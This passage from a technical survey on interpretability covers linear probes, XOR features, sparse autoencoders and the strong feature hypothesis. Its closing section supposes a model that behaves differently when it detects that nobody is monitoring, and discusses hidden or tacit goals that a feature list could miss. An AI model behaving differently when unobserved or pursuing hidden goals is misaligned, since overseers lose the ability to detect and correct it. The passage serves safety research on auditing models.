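The researchers also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described, one for truth in general and one for its XOR with negation:

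| Layer | Share along the general truth direction | Share along the XOR direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| middle layers | larger, and growing | shrinking |

If these shares stand for α² and γ², the model above predicts the reversal. At layer 7, (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) is −0.58, so a probe trained on plain statements should be systematically wrong on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture whether the sentence is negated, but negation is constant in the training data, so it can't separate the training examples. A probe for the XOR would give an AUROC near 0 on negated statements.

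This is the clearest evidence that the mechanism Marks described can break a probe, but it is weaker evidence about useless XORs because this XOR is probably useful.

Bürger and colleagues' method uses both plain and negated statements to fit truth and its XOR with negation as separate directions. It also worked in *Social Priors* (2026), which applied it to the language model Qwen3-32B with statements about cities and Spanish translations. The truth direction was then tested, without refitting, on 200 new statements in 15 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, but the median detection rate was only 50 percent at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

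*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer from plain to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It counts transfer as successful when the AUROC is above 0.5, which in the model above means only that a is more salient than the XOR. A probe can meet this criterion and still lose much of its accuracy.

### Perfect transfer and readable XORs are incompatible

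A theorem by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (ICML 2026) makes Marks's argument more precise. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they asked what an image model's activations must look like if probes trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. For example, a probe for "person" should work on a picture of a person on a cat, even if the training pictures showed only cats on people.

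They require the probes to classify every combination of concepts correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they were trained on. One kind of permitted set contains a starting combination and, for each concept, one example that changes only that concept. They prove that, for on/off concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, each activation vector must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes made by different concepts must be perpendicular to each other.

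If the vectors are sums of this kind, those for the four combinations of a and b form a parallelogram, and by the argument in the first section no linear probe can read a XOR b. A model with readable XORs therefore can't meet these conditions exactly.

The requirement of identical probabilities is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. Even a very faint XOR violates it, although such an XOR would hardly change a probe's accuracy. The vision models they tested, from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, had this additive structure only in part, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that with a purely additive representation, two combinations per concept value are enough to train a probe that works on all the others.

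### Probes that fail without any XOR

Probes can also fail on new combinations when the activations contain no XOR signal. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations that were exact weighted sums of more features than dimensions. The task was to tell whether the first feature's value was above 0.5. When that feature was on, the other active features always came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test.

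With up to 500 features, a linear probe scored about 83 percent on the new combinations. A method that first identified the few active features scored 92 percent, and about 97 percent when given the true feature directions, so the problem was solvable. The probe did worse because features from the second half appeared in training only when the first feature was off, and it learned to use them as evidence against the first feature. This is a spurious correlation between basic features, which supports Shah's view that such failures don't need XORs.

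The same researchers found almost no difference between these methods on real activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, where probes on the raw activations came within 0.2 percentage points of the other methods. Those tests didn't withhold any combinations, and the researchers note that no public benchmark for natural text does, so the size of the effect in language models is still unknown.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probing with sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines, even though the autoencoders aim to separate the features before anyone fits a probe. The baselines were also about as good at exposing spurious correlations.

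Other probes fail because the test task is harder than the training task. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities. On lists of five cities its AUROC was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The longer lists require real counting, so the model may represent the answer differently.

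*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found something similar for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Accuracy largely collapsed when probes were tested on a task they weren't trained on, but new probes trained on each task still did well, so the information was present in a different direction for each task. An XOR between correctness and the type of task would produce this pattern, but so would separate mechanisms for each task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

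Some probes transfer to changed data. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together, then froze them and changed either the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material, one at a time. In all six models, under each change, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did. If the XORs were as salient as the feature, these changes could have reduced the probes to chance performance.

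### Interpreting a probe's accuracy

A probe's high accuracy on held-out data of the same kind shows that the activations separate the labels on that kind of data, but not which feature separates them. Marks had long worried that a truth probe might rely on single words, such as "China", because many large cities are there. If XORs are readable, a probe can also rely on a combination of features. In the film-review prompts that the developers of CCS used, "the review contains 'great'" XOR "the claim says 'positive'" is a good guide to whether the claim is wrong. Marks suspected that this was how CCS could succeed on small models that probably didn't understand the question.

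A probe's accuracy is more informative on data where a known feature has changed. If a probe for a, trained with b off, still works with b on, the signal for a is stronger than the signal for a XOR b. If its accuracy is far below 50 percent, the XOR signal is stronger, as it was for negation in Llama's early layers. Accuracy near 50 percent is ambiguous, because the feature may be absent or the two signals may cancel.

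Training a second probe on the changed data resolves the ambiguity. If the second probe succeeds, the feature is present, and the angle between the two probes' directions shows how much they share. In the model above, the cosine of that angle is (α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²), which is also the fraction of the signal that survives the change. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a similar cosine, adjusted for how the activations vary, explained at least 95 percent of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between domains.

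Even when a probe transfers well, the model may not use the direction it finds. In the same study, probes that worked across many kinds of truth were worse for steering the model's behaviour than probes specific to one kind. The researchers suggest that a general probe may be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

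## Do these results support the strong feature hypothesis or give it too many features?

The strong feature hypothesis is a claim about what a network computes with, and a direction that a probe reads well may play no part in that computation. The results on superposition and XOR can be used to argue for the hypothesis, because sparse linear features are enough to carry out a very wide range of computations, or against it, because activations also contain far more readable combinations of features than anyone could list.

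### What the hypothesis claims

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the weak version, networks use directions to represent some or many of their features. In the strong version, they represent all or nearly all of their features this way. Smith accepts the weak version but points out that finding many linear features doesn't show that networks contain nothing else.

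Much of the research also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. This could be false even if the strong version is true. For example, a network might store a counter along one direction, like the counter a program keeps when it repeats a step. Nobody could work out the counter's meaning from the texts that activate it, because it tracks the network's own procedure, not the text.

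The two assumptions together imply that a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. Some researchers have therefore proposed a safety plan called enumerative safety, which is to list every feature in a model and check whether each one is safe. Smith finds this plan in the 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, and doubts that it is a good strategy if the strong hypothesis is false.

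### The case from those who built the list

The most impressive evidence for the plan comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, or learned features. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others on sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Turning a latent up changed the model's output in line with the latent's apparent meaning, which is evidence that the model uses these features, not only that they can be read from its activations.

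Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The team acknowledges in the abstract that the set of features is incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

The number of working latents kept growing across the three dictionary sizes, with no sign of levelling off. About 2 percent of the latents in the smallest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and this share rose to 35 and then 65 percent in the larger ones, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, so the growth may mean only that a complete list of features would be long. It may also mean that the list has no natural end. As Smith notes, an autoencoder with enough latents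 could give each data point its own.

### Sparse features can run any sparse circuit

The theory of computation in superposition gives some support to the hypothesis. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry out any computation on zeros and ones. As the second section described, Hänni and colleagues show that a ReLU network can imitate such a circuit on linear features in superposition, as long as few of the circuit's signals are on at each stage. So a network that does sparse logic doesn't need any format other than linear features.

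They also estimate that a layer of width d can compute with about d² features, and they recommend dictionaries that grow at that rate. For Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 dimensions, this means about 17 million entries, fewer than in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that the estimate is informal, not a theorem. If it is roughly right, a list of the features a layer uses would be of manageable length.

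But showing that a network could compute in a certain way doesn't show that trained networks do. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction packs circuits into a network about as efficiently, and those circuits may use non-linear, multidimensional representations. So we can't infer from a network's capacity which kind of representation it uses.

The proofs also assume much of the hypothesis. They start with an activation vector that is a sum of features, each multiplied by its own direction, and show that a layer can produce another vector of the same form. This is a real result, because a layer might not have preserved the form, but it doesn't show whether a trained network's activations have that form. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use dense or non-linear features, and that their whole way of looking at the problem may be confused.

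The theorems also don't address the assumption that every direction has an understandable meaning. They apply to any circuit, and the circuit's intermediate signals may be as obscure as the counter in Smith's example.

### What happens if every readable property counts

Suppose we count anything a weighted sum can read from the activations as a feature. Two features a and b have five distinct combinations, if we treat a function and its negation as one: "a AND b", "a OR b", "a XOR b", "a without b" and "b without a". All five are weighted sums of a, b and their AND, so if a and b are already readable, making their AND readable adds five features. A thousand basic features then have about 2.5 million pairwise combinations, and a million have 2.5 trillion. Checking 2.5 trillion combinations at one per second would take 79,000 years, and these counts leave out combinations of three or more features.

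Training isn't needed to produce such a list. In the second section, all the pairwise ANDs were readable from a layer with random weights, so probing would attribute millions of features to that layer that serve no purpose in it.

The XOR results weaken one common argument for the strong feature hypothesis, which relies on the number of properties that linear probes have found. They do not refute the hypothesis, because it concerns the features that a network uses. An XOR that no later layer uses is neither evidence for it nor a counterexample. The results do not affect evidence from interventions, such as the steering of Claude 3 Sonnet.

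Defining features by readability would also make the hypothesis true by definition, because only properties with a linear readout could get onto the list. Shi and colleagues separate claims about a feature into six levels, which help to show how much is missing:

1. The activations carry some information about the feature.
2. A stated kind of decoder can read it to a stated accuracy.
3. The feature's own direction is known.
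4. The recovered features can replace the activations without changing the model's behaviour.
5. Changing the feature changes the behaviour by the claimed route.
6. The account correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

The experiments on XORs of unrelated features reach the second level at most, while the strong feature hypothesis is a sixth-level claim about the entire network.

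### Four ways to shorten the list

A defender of the hypothesis could restrict what counts as a feature in at least four ways. The table applies each restriction to an XOR with no apparent use and to the useful conjunction "is Michael Jordan".

| Features that count | a XOR b | "is Michael Jordan" | Test | Could the hypothesis turn out false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable (no restriction) | yes | yes | a probe | no |
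| Embedded | no, if the sparsest description decides | yes, if it has its own direction | compare sparse descriptions of the activations | yes |
| Used | only if changing it changes the output | yes, if the model looks up the player this way | an intervention | yes, if "used" is defined without reference to directions |
| Sparse | one XOR yes, all of them together no | yes | run the model on the sparse part alone | yes |
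| Basic | no, unless it is useful | probably | none that researchers agree on | only if the list is fixed in advance |

**Embedded features.** Let A and B be the directions of a and b, and let C be whatever the network adds when both are on. The activation vector is then

a·A + b·B + (a AND b)·C.

Since a AND b is half of a + b − (a XOR b), the same vector is also

a·(A + C/2) + b·(B + C/2) − (a XOR b)·C/2.

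The first formula embeds the AND and the second embeds the XOR. They agree on every input, so we can't use the activations to choose between them, but we can choose by sparsity. If three of 1,000 features are on, and there is a term for each feature and each pair, the AND description has six active terms and the XOR description has 2,994.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general version of this. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, and that different sparse combinations give clearly different vectors. If the features also vary freely enough, no other list can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active features, and a shorter list would need at least 2K active features on some inputs. In this sense, the original features are the unique efficient description.

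The free variation condition requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary independently. Features that are only on or off fail it, because each combination gives a single vector. Any list that contains a, b and their AND also fails, because the AND is never on without the other two. A second theorem allows a child feature that is on only when its parent is, but "is Michael Jordan" has two parents, "Michael" and "Jordan". So neither theorem settles the cases that matter most here.

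The embedding restriction also allows accidental conjunctions. If the model processes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, then C is not zero, and "Alice AND not" is embedded in the same way as "is Michael Jordan". The restriction therefore removes the XORs but may leave one AND for every pair of features.

A researcher also cannot find the embedded direction by fitting a probe. Garg and colleagues construct features that a weighted sum can read accurately, even with weights almost perpendicular to the features' directions. This requires the weights or the directions to be long.

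Counting only the features a model uses is the restriction closest to Smith's wording, and the only one that could separate "is Michael Jordan" from "Alice AND not". There is a clear test for the first. If removing C when the model reads "Michael Jordan" stops it from answering "basketball", while it still answers correctly about other Michaels, the model uses the conjunction. If it still answers "basketball", it may be adding up separate clues from the two names, as described in the fourth section. For the XOR of "true" and "banana", nobody can say in advance what removing the feature should change.

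A test of the hypothesis should start from a variable that the network demonstrably relies on and check whether it has a direction. The definition of "used" should not start from directions, because pushing the activations far enough in almost any direction changes the output a little. If every such direction counted as a used feature, the hypothesis would again be true by definition. Object counts in vision models are a possible counterexample to the hypothesis, since they influence the answer although a probe reads them poorly.

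A single XOR can pass a test for sparsity. If a and b are each on for 5 percent of texts, independently, their XOR is on for 9.5 percent, which is still fairly rare. XORs are dense only as a collection, so the sparsity condition has to apply to the whole list of features rather than to each one. A sparsity test would also exclude useful features that are common, such as "the text is in English".

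The hypothesis then becomes the claim that the network computes using only the sparse part of its activations, which researchers can test by discarding everything else. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 latents, about 44 of them active at a time. Replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction kept 98 percent of the performance that the model loses when those activations are set to zero. This measure is generous because setting a middle layer to zero ruins the model, so the missing 2 percent could reflect a good deal of computation.

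Useless XORs are by definition not basic features. The feature "is Michael Jordan", which combines two names, is a less obvious case. It probably counts as basic, because the model can attach facts to it, such as a sport and a team, that follow from neither name alone.

But no one has a reliable way to tell from the activations which features a model has reason to track, and people may not agree either. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. If a defender can call every problematic feature derived, no result could count against the hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to fix the list of basic features before looking for their directions.

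### Do sparse autoencoders find combinations or their parts?

In practice, researchers use sparse autoencoders to propose the list of features. Hänni and colleagues extend their warning about probes to autoencoders and advise caution about how many of the features found this way the model actually uses. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, regardless of how later layers use them.

The sparse random layer from the second section shows how the strong feature hypothesis could count far too many features. With three features on, the layer's 10,000 activations are almost exactly the sum of three directions, one for each true AND. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 499,500 pairs of features could therefore describe the layer very well with three latents active at a time. Each latent would clearly mean that two particular features are both on. But the layer's connections were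 chosen at random, and later computation might not use any of these ANDs.

A dictionary can also contain a conjunction that the network never computed. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A blue square is then the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, with no extra term C. A dictionary can describe these shapes using six latents, with two active at a time, or nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. If the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1, using nine latents instead of six reduces the sum of the latents' activations, which many autoencoders penalise, from 2 to 1.41. Training with this penalty therefore favours the nine latents.

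Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small by training a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. The first had 49,152 latents and the second had 2,304, of which about four were active for each direction. The second autoencoder broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of similar size. Leask and colleagues concluded that larger dictionaries often contain compositions, and that no single dictionary size gives the model's true units.

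The decomposition explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, while the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent. But some of the remaining 45 percent may be specific to Einstein. If so, the latent is partly a composition and partly a feature in its own right.

Correlations between features can also cause a dictionary's latents to mix them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. When one feature tended to occur with others, their latents included a positive component of its direction, and when it tended to be absent while the others were present, that component was negative. The latents did not mix features that were independent.

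The newest evidence is more favourable to the hypothesis. Smith argued in 2024 that if a true list of features exists, a wide enough autoencoder should converge on it, and that nobody had seen this happen even in toy models. Peng and colleagues tested for a similar convergence. Their theory predicts that a small dictionary should find the most common features and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

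About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually near zero.

They also found latents for broad and narrow concepts side by side, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. In some cases, a broad feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. For example, the feature for words starting with "a" split into features for longer beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and later returned.

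These matches are loose, because two directions counted as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. They are not due to chance, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The experiments also don't show that the models use the shared directions, and an embedding model's final vector may be organised differently from a middle layer of a chatbot.

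The two studies may disagree partly because they allowed different numbers of latents to be active. In Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, the average number of active latents stayed near 43 as dictionary size grew from 3,072 to 98,304. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 in their smallest dictionaries to 128 in their largest. When they allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, the temporary loss of the "a" feature disappeared. They suspect that such splitting happens mainly because the limit on active latents is too low, which favors latents that combine several features.

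Smith's coloured shapes also fall outside their theorem, because each shape always appears at full strength with exactly one colour. If "blue" and "square" could vary in strength independently, one latent for "blue square" could no longer reproduce every mixture, and the six parts would fit better. Finding out whether a model's features vary in this way requires examining real activations, and no study seems to have tested both explanations on the same model.

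### Can a list of features make a model safe?

If the list contains only basic features, checking them one by one would miss dangers that lie in their combinations, even if every direction on the list has a clear meaning. "The user asks for a password" and "nobody is monitoring this conversation" are both ordinary things for a model to detect, but a model that behaves differently when both are true could be dangerous. Including all the derived features would bring the list back to 2.5 trillion entries. Leaving them off makes it short enough to check, but the check then also has to cover what the network does with combinations of basic features.

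A harmful-sounding feature is hard to judge by itself. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking but warned against reading too much into them, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

A list of features may also miss behaviour that doesn't correspond to any feature. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls knowledge tacit when a system acts on it without representing it explicitly anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere in the program. A goal could be tacit in the same way, so a model might pursue something that no entry on the list describes.

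These objections matter less to a researcher who only wants to find examples. Finding out whether a model represents deception takes one good direction, which even an incomplete dictionary may contain. But guaranteeing that the model contains nothing dangerous requires both halves of the strong hypothesis to be true, and some way to check combinations of features.
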